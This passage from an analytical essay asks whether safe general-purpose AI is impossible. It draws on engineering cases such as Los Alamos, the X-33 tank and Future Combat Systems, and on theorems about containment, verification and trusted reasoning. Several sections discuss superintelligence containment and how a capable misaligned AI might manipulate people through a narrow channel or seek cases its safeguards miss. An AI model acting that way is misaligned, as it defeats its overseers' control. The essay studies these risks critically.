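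J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, reorganised it that month around implosion, with one division for the device and another for its explosives. In August General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, gave the Army a new timetable. He promised implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well, and a uranium bomb, which still used the gun method, by 1 August that year. Implosion "looked like a long shot" at the time, but the project had an implosion weapon ready by August 1945.

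The infeasible component ruled out one design, and the project recovered in about a year. It had unusual advantages, since a small group had already been studying implosion and the project had enormous resources and a second material to fall back on. It is less clear how much depended on finding a replacement. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests that, with uranium scarce, a wartime bomb might have been impossible without some way to use plutonium, but Groves had treated the uranium bomb as the more certain of the two. If the goal was one bomb before the war ended, plutonium may not have been necessary.

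### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on machine translation, came much closer to claiming impossibility. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he called such translation a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future. By "high quality" he meant comparable to a qualified human translator's work.

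Bar-Hillel's example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start work on machine translation, had suggested looking at more of the words on either side of an ambiguous word. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, but not for machines. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who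 knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer them in the same circumstances as a person would.

The argument has the deductive form, with a necessary component (knowledge of the world) and a claim that nobody can supply it. The claim of necessity has held up fairly well, since grammar alone doesn't settle what "pen" means here. The claim of infeasibility failed because Bar-Hillel assumed that engineers would have to write the encyclopedia themselves. Today's language models learn a great deal about the world by predicting words in huge collections of text, and they generally translate his example correctly. Engineers found a way to make the component that he had not imagined, rather than replacing it as they did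 at Los Alamos.

Getting one famous sentence right doesn't mean machines have reached his full goal, and it is weak evidence of how well they translate other texts. He was willing to accept that a whole scientific article might contain no sentences like this one, but he said a human would have to check the output as long as such sentences sometimes occurred. People now rely on unchecked machine translation for many everyday purposes, but professional translators still revise legal and medical texts, and quality is lower in languages with little written material.

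Some of Bar-Hillel's claims were more wrong than others. "Not in the foreseeable future" was a good forecast for several decades, but the example does not support his stronger claim that machines would never succeed. In the same paper, he put the last few per cent of the work beyond every conceivable effort, and Bar-Hillel (1962) reported that he and a growing minority were by then quite certain machines would "never approach" qualified translators, even on scientific texts.

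His practical advice was also sound. He gave up the requirement of full automation but kept most of the goal, since a translation service could use a machine for part of the work and a person for the rest. His wider survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), described commercial translation of this kind as attainable in the near future. He thought that researchers who insisted on full automation were delaying something useful.

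### The X-33's hydrogen tank

Lockheed Martin designed the X-33 for NASA in the late 1990s as a test vehicle for VentureStar, a reusable spaceplane that would reach orbit without dropping any stages. Such a vehicle has to be very light, so the designers chose a liquid hydrogen tank made of carbon-fibre composite, with a honeycomb core between two thin skins.

NASASpaceflight's *X-33/VentureStar* (2006), a trade-press history, reports that the designers ignored engineers who had warned that a pressurised honeycomb tank of this kind was "simply doomed to failure". In a November 1999 test, the tank held its full load of hydrogen under pressure and simulated flight forces. About 15 minutes after the test team drained it, part of the outer skin and core broke away from the inner skin.

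James Reeder, a NASA engineer who worked on the investigation, explains the cause in *X33 Hydrogen Tank Failure* (2012). Tiny cracks in the inner skin had let hydrogen into the honeycomb, and the extreme cold had drawn in nitrogen from outside. As the tank warmed, these gases expanded and pushed the layers apart. The glue was also weaker than the design assumed, which the team knew before the test, and somebody had left a three-inch strip of tape in the joint. The analysis didn't predict a failure when it used average values for pressure and strength. The investigators blamed a combination of all these factors, so the failure doesn't show that composite hydrogen tanks can't work.

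Reeder says the project "had a path forward". It could have switched to a metal tank or repaired the composite design, for example by using layers half as thick. FlightGlobal reported NASA's estimate that replacing the tank would delay the first flight by at least two years. But the engines also had serious problems, and mobile phone masts had reduced demand for the telephone satellites that VentureStar might have launched. The project ended in 2001, and the tank contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

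Engineers later built large composite hydrogen tanks. Boeing made one 5.5 metres across, and NASA (2014) announced that it had survived repeated changes of pressure while holding almost 30,000 gallons of liquid hydrogen. *Composite Cryotank Technologies and Development*, by Jackson, Vickers and Fikes, reports that the design was about a third lighter than one in aluminium-lithium, and that thin layers helped resist the cracking that had let hydrogen through the X-33's inner skin. The tank leaked slightly more than a long lunar mission would allow, but well below the limit for a rocket stage. One joint held when cold, although standard calculations had implied that it would fail.

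Boeing's tank was cylindrical and lacked the X-33's complicated lobes, so the earlier critics may have been right about the particular tank they were shown. Progress towards flight has also been slow. NASASpaceflight's *With all-composite cryogenic tank, Boeing eyes mass-reducing space, aviation applications* (2022) describes another Boeing tank, built for a military spaceplane and tested on the ground at NASA. In October 2025 a company in Augsburg was making a two-metre tank for a European project to replace the metal tanks on the upper stage of the Ariane 6 rocket. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) said that nobody had implemented such an approach before.

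The case also shows that the project has to be named precisely, because a component that one vehicle needs may be unnecessary for another. A heavier metal tank might have been good enough for the X-33, which only had to test technologies. But the X-33 was supposed to lead to a spaceplane, VentureStar, and if VentureStar could not have reached orbit with a metal tank, it needed a lighter one.

### Future Combat Systems

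Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the US Army's plan for brigades with 14 new weapon systems connected by a network. The Army wanted vehicles light enough to transport by air to distant wars, and hoped better information would make up for thinner armour. The Army started development in 2003 and later estimated the cost at $159 billion.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the technologies' progress on a readiness scale. At level 6, engineers have tested a representative prototype in relevant conditions. At level 7, a prototype in its final form has worked in a realistic setting. Under its policy, the Defence Department preferred technologies to reach level 7 before development began. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) gives the Army's ratings.

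| Readiness level | 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 | January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or above | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| 5 or below | 42 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 52 | 46 | 44 | 44 |

These figures slightly overstate progress. The Army had removed some technologies from the list, and independent reviewers had not yet confirmed 13 of its level 6 ratings from 2009. Government Executive's *GAO* (2008) reports that auditors found eight technologies had made no progress in five years or were less mature than at the start.

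Still, by the Army's ratings, 40 of the 44 had reached at least level 6, and the auditors' summaries identify no component that was impossible to make. The trouble came from making all the parts work together. The vehicles grew from 19 to 29 tons, so the Army dropped its plan to carry them in C-130 transport aircraft. The software grew from 33 million lines of code to over 114 million. A brigade's network might need 5,000 connected radios, but tests had used only 30. Paul Francis, a senior GAO official, told the Senate in *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) that the programme was "not executable within reasonable bounds" of technology, engineering, time or money.

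Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended FCS as a single programme that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* describes the Army's plan to give its existing brigades the most useful FCS technologies in packages every two years, upgrade some older equipment, and develop a new armoured vehicle. The Army cancelled that vehicle too, in 2014.

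Whether the project failed or only one design did depends on the goal. If the goal was to modernise the Army, only a design failed, and work continued by other means. If it was to field a brigade of light vehicles that relied on a network for protection, the project failed. This distinction is useful only if people write down the goal before they know the result, because afterwards they can describe it more vaguely to avoid calling a project a failure, or more narrowly to call a change of plan one.

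### Delay, cost or cancellation

Programmes that start with immature technology are common, and most of them aren't cancelled as FCS was. In 2007 GAO found that only 16% of the weapon systems it assessed had fully mature technologies when development began. Costs had grown by 32.3% in programmes that began with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones.

The pattern has continued in the Pentagon's fast-track route for programmes that should produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. A few of these technologies had not reached the proof-of-concept stage. GAO says this made it harder to deliver on time. It recommends removing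 such a technology from the programme if it could delay a basic working product, so that the rest can go ahead.

The usual recorded results are therefore extra cost and delay. But neither comparison counts cancellations, and a review of current programmes will tend to miss those already cancelled. The cost figures also don't prove that immaturity caused the whole difference, because the most ambitious programmes probably have more immature technologies and more of every other kind of problem. Above all, "immature" means that engineers have not yet shown that something works, whereas "infeasible" means that they can't make it work within the limits. The auditors measured immaturity, so their figures don't show how often infeasibility caused a delay.

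### Looking for a base rate

None of this can test Ellen's claim that most engineering problems people could specify have no solution. Experts and funders already thought each of these projects might work, whereas his claim also covers problems nobody would bother to fund.

It is unclear what "most" means here, because the proportion of problems that can be solved depends on how the problems are chosen. Suppose the cheapest shelf that can hold 100 kilograms costs £10, and people ask for one with price limits chosen at random. If the limits range from £1 to £100, about 90% of the requests can be met. If they range from £1 to £11, only about 10% can. Engineers also drop requirements that prove too hard, which can make an unsolvable problem solvable.

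The four cases above show what can happen, but famous cases can't show how often an infeasible component ends the projects people attempt. People remember famous successes because they succeeded, often after experts had said they would not, and a failure usually has to be very expensive or embarrassing to become well known. The date of a survey also affects which components it counts as infeasible. A survey in 1980 would have listed high-quality machine translation, and one in 2001 might have included large composite hydrogen tanks.

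A useful sample would start from a complete register of projects at the moment they began, including those that somebody later cancelled quietly. For each one, the researchers would record the goal and the components that the team then believed necessary. After a fixed number of years, people who had not taken part would sort those components into five groups:

- the team made the component as planned;
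- it made the component in some other way;
- it replaced the component;
- it relaxed the requirement;
- it gave up the project because of the component.

Projects that ended for other reasons, such as a change of government, would need a separate count.

GAO's yearly reviews are a good starting point because they record how ready each programme's technologies are. The 2026 assessment covers 104 of the costliest weapon programmes, which is not a large sample for estimating how often an infeasible component ends a programme. If researchers followed 40 programmes and none ended for that reason, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about 300 programmes without a single case to lower that limit to 1%. A rate for weapons would also be only a rough guide to other fields, particularly one as different as general-purpose AI.

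### When no redesign can help

Sometimes the goal itself rules out every design. For example, no program can shorten every computer file and always restore the original. There are eight files of three bits but only seven shorter ones, even counting the empty file, so at least two of the eight would share a compressed version, and the program couldn't restore both correctly. In general, there are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones. A cleverer program wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the program works. Perpetual motion machines are also impossible whatever their design, but the proof rests on physics instead of counting.

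A proof that a goal is impossible rules out every design for that goal, but a slightly different goal may still be feasible. For example, no lossless compression program can shorten every file. Compression programs are still useful because people only need them to shorten the files they actually have, which contain a lot of repetition.

Redesign, then, cannot save a project when every way of reaching the goal requires the same job to be done and nothing that does that job can exist. Bar-Hillel had a good case for the first condition but not the second, while the compression proof establishes both.

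### Which requirements of safe AI are like this

The same two conditions apply to the requirements that critics have put forward for safe general-purpose AI.

| Requirement | Does every design need it? | Is it impossible in every form? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out every order that anyone could put into words | No | Yes, because some orders contradict themselves |
| Machinery that maintains and rebuilds itself without people | No, people can keep running the factories | Nobody has shown this |
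| Detecting every effect the AI has on the world | No, only the effects that could lead to catastrophe | Almost certainly |
| A guarantee of no dangerous fault, ever | Only if the goal demands zero risk | Disputed |
| Preventing catastrophic effects for as long as the AI runs | Yes | Disputed |
| Not killing everyone on the first occasion it could | Yes, if the AI ever becomes that capable | Nobody has shown this |

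Safe general-purpose AI doesn't need the components that are most clearly impossible in the table. Only the last two requirements follow from the goal, and nobody has proved that either is impossible for every design. Yampolskiy's insistence on zero risk makes the guarantee necessary again, but only by changing the project, much as requiring a compression program to shorten every file would.

People would have to keep choosing to run the factories, and Ellen forecasts that they won't. If the forecast is right, safe designs may be possible, but people won't stick to them. That would be a serious reason to expect failure, but the forecast concerns politics and business rather than what engineers can build.

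The engineering record is also limited because, in each of the hardware cases, people discovered the problem while they could still do something about it. The plutonium measurements came before anyone had built a plutonium weapon, the X-33's tank broke on a test stand, and auditors warned about FCS years before its planned production. Engineers usually need a failure or a warning before they replace a component, and then enough time to replace it. If Yudkowsky is right that some faults in AI will appear only when the system can already kill everyone, it could be too late to switch to a better design even if one exists.

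## What impossibility theorems about AI establish

Some people who think safe AI is impossible support their view with theorems. An impossibility theorem proves that nothing can meet certain requirements together under stated assumptions. The deductive argument would be complete if a theorem showed that no general-purpose AI, whatever its design, could avoid causing a catastrophe for as long as it ran. Whether a given theorem shows that safe AI is impossible depends on what it rules out and whether a safe AI needs what it rules out.

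### Two servers with no connection

Ellen lists several problems that researchers tried to solve before somebody showed that they had no solution. One concerns databases. A bank usually keeps copies of its data on several servers, in case one breaks. In 2000 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that no such database can guarantee three properties at once. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a precise version in 2002. Engineers call it the CAP theorem, after the initials of the properties:

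- Consistency: anyone who reads a value gets the result of the latest change, as if there were only one copy.
- Availability: every working server answers every request.
- Partition tolerance: the database keeps its promises even if the network loses messages between servers.

To see why, suppose that servers in London and Tokyo both record a balance of £100, and the connection between them fails. A customer in London withdraws all the money. The London server has to respond, so it pays out and records a balance of £0. Her husband then requests the balance from the Tokyo server, which has no way to detect the withdrawal. If it returns £100, the database isn't consistent. If it waits for the connection to be restored, which may never happen, the database isn't available. Better software wouldn't help, because information about the withdrawal can't reach Tokyo while the connection is down.

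In *CAP Twelve Years Later* (2012), Brewer complained that the popular summary, "two out of three", had misled designers. Connections rarely fail, so a database can be both consistent and available nearly all the time. When a connection does fail, designers can choose for each operation which property to give up, and how much of it. In one of his examples, a cash machine that loses contact with the bank can keep paying out money up to a limit of perhaps $200, and the bank deals with any overdrafts later.

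The theorem is true, but banks never needed the guarantee it rules out. They needed a database that is nearly always right and whose mistakes they can afford to correct. The second condition is the harder one to carry over to AI, because nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone.

### How to take a theorem apart

In physics, a no-go theorem is a proof that some kind of theory cannot work. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, analyses such a proof as a contradiction between several elements, including a goal, the framework in which the problem is stated, physical assumptions, and the mathematics that represents those assumptions. The contradiction shows that at least one element must be given up, but not which one.

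In the CAP theorem, the goal is a database that is always consistent and available. The framework is a model of servers that exchange messages, and the main physical assumption is that messages can get lost. A designer can give up the assumption by keeping all the data on one machine, or relax the goal by accepting an occasional out-of-date account balance.

Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. In the 1960s, physicists wanted to combine two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries involve space and time, such as moving an experiment to another place, and internal ones involve changing one type of particle into another. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the two kinds could coexist only without affecting each other. Most work on the problem stopped. A few years later, three groups with other aims combined the symmetries, and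 none of their first papers mentioned the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had also assumed, without saying so, that a structure called a Lie algebra represents the symmetries, and the three groups used a more general kind of algebra. The result was supersymmetry, a theory the theorem had seemed to rule out, though experiments have found no sign of supersymmetry in nature.

Physicists can also be slow to notice that a proof does not support its conclusion. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no deeper theory with hidden variables could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of his assumptions was equivalent to what he wanted to prove. Hardly anyone noticed her objection, and in 1963 two physicists still called his answer "rather decisive". John Bell criticized the proof in 1966.

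Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best understood, at first, as "go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions to explore. He chose cases in which physicists found a way around the theorem, so these cases can't show how often that happens. He also accepts that impossibility becomes more credible if every alternative fails. The theorems of computer science rest on fewer assumptions about the physical world than those of physics. His analysis matters most when someone draws a conclusion about AI from a theorem about programs.

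Dardashti also notes that ruling out a goal doesn't necessarily rule out a weaker one, as with the compression programs. A proof that perfect safety is impossible therefore doesn't show that adequate safety is impossible.

### A checker for every program

Many impossibility results about AI go back to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every program.

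1. Suppose that somebody has written a program called Check. It reads any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and asks Check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If Check answers "it stops", Contrary runs for ever. If Check answers "it runs for ever", Contrary stops.
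4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Check answers that Contrary stops, it runs for ever, and if Check answers that it runs for ever, it stops. Check is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose an engineer wants a checker that can tell, for any program, whether it will ever open a certain valve. For any program, we can write a second one that first runs the original in a simulation, where it can't touch the valve, and then opens the valve. The second program opens the valve if and only if the original halts, so a perfect valve checker would also solve the halting problem.

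Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. "Never harms anyone" is such a property if somebody can define harm precisely enough.

### Every program or one program

A proof that no method gives the right answer for every program does not imply that there is some program for which no method gives the right answer, or that nobody can prove any program safe. Similarly, every lock can have a key even if no single key opens them all.

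Anyone who reads a program that prints a greeting and stops can prove that it will never open the valve. Engineers can also use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". Such a checker can be correct whenever it gives a definite answer, and the engineers can refuse to run any program it doesn't label "safe". They will reject some harmless programs, but they can usually rewrite those in a form that is easier to check.

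A designer can also avoid having to analyze the program. Suppose that a program can reach the valve only through a filter that deletes every command to open it. The designer can then prove, without knowing anything about the program, that the program and filter together never open the valve. People can therefore build a safe system even though Rice's theorem prevents them from sorting all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

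Researchers have used this approach on real software. In 2009 a team in Australia announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The core has about 8,700 lines of C code. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from changing another's memory without permission, whatever the programs do. The proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works as its makers describe.

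This is still far from a proof about advanced AI. In 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. The main obstacles are that a modern neural network contains billions of learned numbers and that nobody has written a specification of "does no harm" that a proof could use. The halting problem has little to do with it, because a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so that calculation always stops.

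### Containing a superintelligence

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Haider summarises the proof in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* and uses it to argue that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible.

The proof concerns an AI that can run any program and a world that can supply any input. By assumption, the AI's code includes an operation that harms people and takes a finite time to finish. To contain the AI perfectly, people would need to work out whether it will ever carry out this operation. Nobody can do this in every case, for the same reason that nobody can build a perfect valve checker.

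The argument assumes that containment requires a correct prediction about an arbitrary program. But a developer only has to contain the program it has decided to run, not every program somebody could write. The ability to run any program doesn't make containment impossible either. An ordinary laptop has that ability, and the seL4 kernel can still keep the programs on a computer from altering one another's memory.

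A better argument for pessimism is that an AI that gives advice can do harm by persuading somebody to open the valve, and a filter would have to block that too. Haider reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that complete isolation would lose the AI's benefits, while even a narrow channel might let it manipulate people. This is a serious difficulty, but it is a claim about people and what they want from AI, which the halting problem does not prove.

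Others reply that the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps without outside input, it must repeat a state, which means it will never stop. So the halting problem is solvable in principle for finite machines. But even 1,000 bits allow more states than anyone could work through, so finite memory gives little reason for optimism in practice.

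Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy reviewed such results in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023), published in the peer-reviewed *ACM Computing Surveys*. They sort the theorems by how they work. For example, some derive a contradiction, some show that two situations look the same to an observer, as they did to the Tokyo server, and others show that a calculation would take too long. The survey is more cautious than Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems are too specific or depend on hidden assumptions that limit their use. They concluded that the results based on contradiction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

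### A trusted reasoner that cannot answer a puzzle about itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) have since proved a more careful version of the argument from self-reference. Their paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, shows that no AI system can have three properties together.

- It is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
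- It reasons at human level if, whenever a human can prove the answer to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system, A, always finishes its work and involves no randomness. A has to decide whether a certain program always stops, and that program runs A on this same question. If A answers that the program always stops, the program runs for ever. Otherwise it stops at once. An accurate A can't answer that the program always stops, because giving that answer would make it false, so the program stops. People who trust A to be accurate can work this out, but A can never give the correct answer.

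The theorem depends heavily on the third definition. Under it, a system that diagnosed every disease and solved every open problem in mathematics would not reason at human level if it had to answer "don't know" to this one puzzle. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. People also face puzzles of this kind. You can't truthfully answer the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", but your friends can work out the answer once you stay silent.

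The second definition also matters, because the people prove only that the program stops *if A is accurate*, and then assume that it is. If A is inaccurate, their conclusion may be false. So it is not obvious that they can do something A can't.

Other versions of the theorem rule out some simple workarounds. Retraining A to solve the puzzle produces a new system, and somebody can write a new puzzle about that one. Asking only whether a program stops within a time limit doesn't help much either. For any limit of T steps, people who trust A can easily prove that a certain program will not stop within the limit, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. Even if the system only has to estimate the probability of stopping to within 25 percentage points, it gives no answer for some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

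The version of the theorem most relevant to safety concerns whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. An accurate and trusted system can't match people on every question of this kind. But the theorem applies to a system that never enters a harmful state itself, so it describes a limit on what a harmless AI could do and doesn't show that a safe AI is impossible.

Panigrahy and Sharan published the paper in 2026 in the proceedings of the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, a peer-reviewed conference. The central proof is also short enough for readers to check themselves.

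### "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, makes much broader claims. Its five "pillars of impossibility" are that safe AI systems are too rare to find, that they are too hard to check, that they cannot be learned from the available data, that safety rules contain too much information to store, and that training for capability works against safety. The paper claims that each pillar is sufficient on its own to establish impossibility. Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique, but at least two of the main arguments have serious problems.

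The second pillar is a theorem about how hard it is to check an AI's policy, which is its rule for turning inputs into outputs. Yao defines a policy's error rate as the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. According to the theorem, checking whether this rate is below a very small limit is "coNP-complete". Roughly, this means that one unsafe input is enough to show that a policy fails the check, but most computer scientists believe no fast method can rule out such an input for every possible policy.

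The proof turns a logical formula with m true-or-false variables into a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values, and checking this is a well-known hard problem. This reduction is sound, but like Rice's theorem, it concerns a method that works for all policies, and some policies are easy to check.

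The proof that checking is hard also covers only error limits below 1 in 2^m, where m is the number of bits in the input. A single unsafe input would exceed any such limit. Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of one in a billion. The proof doesn't cover that rate once inputs have 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, because the range it covers shrinks as m grows. This contradicts Yao's claim that the rate falls within that range for any sufficiently complex system.

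The first main claim is that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible settings of a neural network, as the points on a line do in a plane, so settings chosen at random would have zero probability of being safe. The proof takes a network's margin of safety to be a continuous function of its settings, and relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the required level. But a continuous margin that is above that level stays above it for all sufficiently small changes. A network that is safe by some margin is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, which together fill a region with positive volume. For example, a network that refuses every request by a wide margin will still refuse after a tiny adjustment, so it is a counterexample even though it is useless.

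In an experiment in the same paper, Yao generated 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard rate below 1%. This standard is looser than the theorem's, so the result doesn't directly refute the theorem. It does suggest that acceptable policies can be rare but still possible to find, even by chance.

Another calculation assumes that exactly one of all the possible functions from inputs to yes-or-no answers is safe. With four-bit inputs, that is 1 in 65,536, and the proportion falls extremely fast as inputs get longer. Such rarity would be a barrier if developers chose functions at random. But engineers easily build calculators, even though exactly one function multiplies numbers correctly.

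The third pillar's more useful point is that developers need data on millions of cases to have a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster even once, and nobody can collect real examples of human extinction. Simulations and reasoning about causes can fill some of this gap, but it is hard to know how much.

### A theorem about approximate agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which people and AIs have to reach agreement on a number of objectives. They need only agree approximately and with high probability, but he proves a lower limit on how much they must communicate to do so. Once there are enough objectives or participants, they must communicate a great deal, no matter how much computing power they have or how rational they are.

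The paper appears in the peer-reviewed proceedings of a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its theorem concerns the resources needed to reach agreement, so it doesn't show that agreement is impossible. Nayebi also gives methods for reaching agreement and conditions under which fewer resources are needed. A designer could respond by aligning an AI with a small number of objectives, such as letting people correct it and switch it off, instead of with everything that everyone values. The theorem doesn't establish whether those few objectives would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

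### Exact and approximate safety

The obvious objection to most of these theorems is that nobody needs perfection. Some methods that sometimes make mistakes are still extremely reliable. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard test for large primes, can mistake another number for a prime, but each round, with fresh random choices, has at least a 75% chance of exposing a number that is not prime. After 40 rounds, the chance of a mistake is at most about 1 in 10^24, far smaller than the chance that the computer malfunctions. A theorem that rules out an error rate of zero doesn't establish whether the lowest achievable rate is one in a trillion or one in two.

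Haider accepts the practical side of this objection. Haider argues that perfect containment is impossible, then recommends methods with a small error rate, citing Alfonseca and colleagues in support. On this view, the theorems are a reason to spend money on detecting and limiting failures instead of seeking a guarantee.

One reply is that this works for fixed programs but not for systems that learn and modify themselves, because a proof about one version may not apply to the next. Haider illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI called Deep Thought 1, which acts only if it can prove that the consequences will be good. It has to design a more capable successor whose actions it can't all foresee, so it tries to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, prevents this. A consistent formal system can't, in general,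 prove that everything it proves is true, let alone everything a stronger system proves.

But this result limits what Deep Thought 1 can prove, not how its successor will behave. Mathematicians rely on the rules of arithmetic even though they can't prove the rules consistent using those rules alone. An AI could likewise accept very strong evidence instead of proof, or build a successor that uses a weaker system of proof than its own. Engineers can also keep a proof valid as a system learns by keeping one part of the system fixed. The filter in front of the valve works however much the program behind it changes, as long as the program can't alter the filter or reach the valve some other way. That condition is hard to meet if the system is intelligent enough to look for other ways.

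The second reply is that even tiny failure rates are unacceptable when everyone could die. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. To keep the risk below 1% for a century, the chance per decision would have to be about 3 in 10^15. The calculation assumes that every decision carries the same chance of catastrophe. In practice, nearly all decisions could not kill everyone, and people could prevent or undo the effects of many of those that could.

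Even where a low failure rate would be enough, it is hard to show that an AI has one. As with the weapon programmes, a record without failures only sets an upper limit on the rate. Being 95% confident that an AI fails less than once in a billion situations would take about three billion tests without a failure, chosen at random from the situations it will meet. But situations are not always random, and Yao's most persuasive argument is that a capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the rare cases its safeguards miss, as a human attacker would. The prime test avoids this problem because its error limit holds for every number, including one chosen by an attacker, but nobody has a comparable limit for AI.

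People who rely on approximate safety need to show how low the failure rate is, and at present they can't. This is a good reason to doubt any particular claim that an AI is safe enough. But to show that approximate safety is impossible, someone would have to prove that the rate can't be made low enough.

### What a proof would have to show

In a 2006 passage that Ellen quotes, Yudkowsky described two forms such a proof could take. The first would show that an AI can't copy or modify itself many times with "knowable stability" and a low total probability of failure. The second would show that nobody can reliably tie an AI's decisions to the results its programmers intend, with a low total probability of failure, while the AI's picture of the world keeps changing.

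This standard is useful because it concerns low risk, not zero risk, and counts failures over the whole series of changes. It is lenient in one respect, because a proof could meet it by showing that people can't *know* that an AI is stable, even if it is. Such a proof would establish what Ellen calls uncontainability, but not that the AI will kill everyone.

| Result | Does it apply to every design? | Does it rule out a low failure rate? |
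|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues, containment | No, only to a checker for all programs | No |
| Panigrahy and Sharan, trusted reasoning | No, a system can answer "don't know" to some puzzles that people can solve | No |
| Yao, checking | No, some policies are easy to check | No |
| Yao, rarity of safe policies | It would, but the proof fails | No |
| Löb's theorem, self-modification | No, only to AIs that insist on a certain kind of proof | No |
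| Nayebi, agreement | No, only to agreement on many objectives or among many participants | No, it sets a minimum cost |

Nayebi's theorem comes closest in form to Yudkowsky's standard, because it already allows for approximation and a chance of failure. To meet that standard, a theorem would need a similar lower limit on the total chance of failure over many rounds of self-modification, whatever the design. Its assumptions would also have to describe real machines that learn, including those given outside help, a fixed filter or a limited task. If the proof held only for machines without these aids, a designer could respond by adding them.

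## Whether required components fail independently, and how well people judge it

No theorem has settled whether safe AI is possible, so people who argue from a long list of requirements have to estimate how likely each one is to fail and whether the failures are correlated. Reliability engineers have worked on the same problem since the Second World War, for machines they could test.

### Lusser's law

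The University of St Andrews' *A brief history of reliability* recounts post-war reports that the first ten of Germany's V-1 flying bombs all failed, either exploding on the launch pad or coming down early in the English Channel. The builders had tried hard to use good parts. The team asked Robert Lusser to analyse the weapon, and he worked out that if a machine needs every one of its parts, its reliability (the chance that it works) is the product of its parts' reliabilities.

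Engineers say that required parts are in series, like the bulbs on an old string of Christmas lights, where one dead bulb put out the others. Lusser's law calculates the probability that the whole system works by multiplying the probabilities that each part works, which assumes that the parts fail independently.

Engineers can also use the law backwards, to work out how reliable each part must be. If a machine has 1,000 equally reliable parts in series and must work 90% of the time, each part may fail only about once in 9,500 uses. A designer can compare that figure with test results to see which parts need improving. But the law applies only to parts that exist, and Ellen and Landry doubt that anybody can make a certain component.

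In the mid-1950s Lusser ran the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, the American centre where Wernher von Braun's team developed rockets. According to The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, he suspected that nobody could make the rockets' propulsion systems reliable enough.

### What the product left out of Apollo

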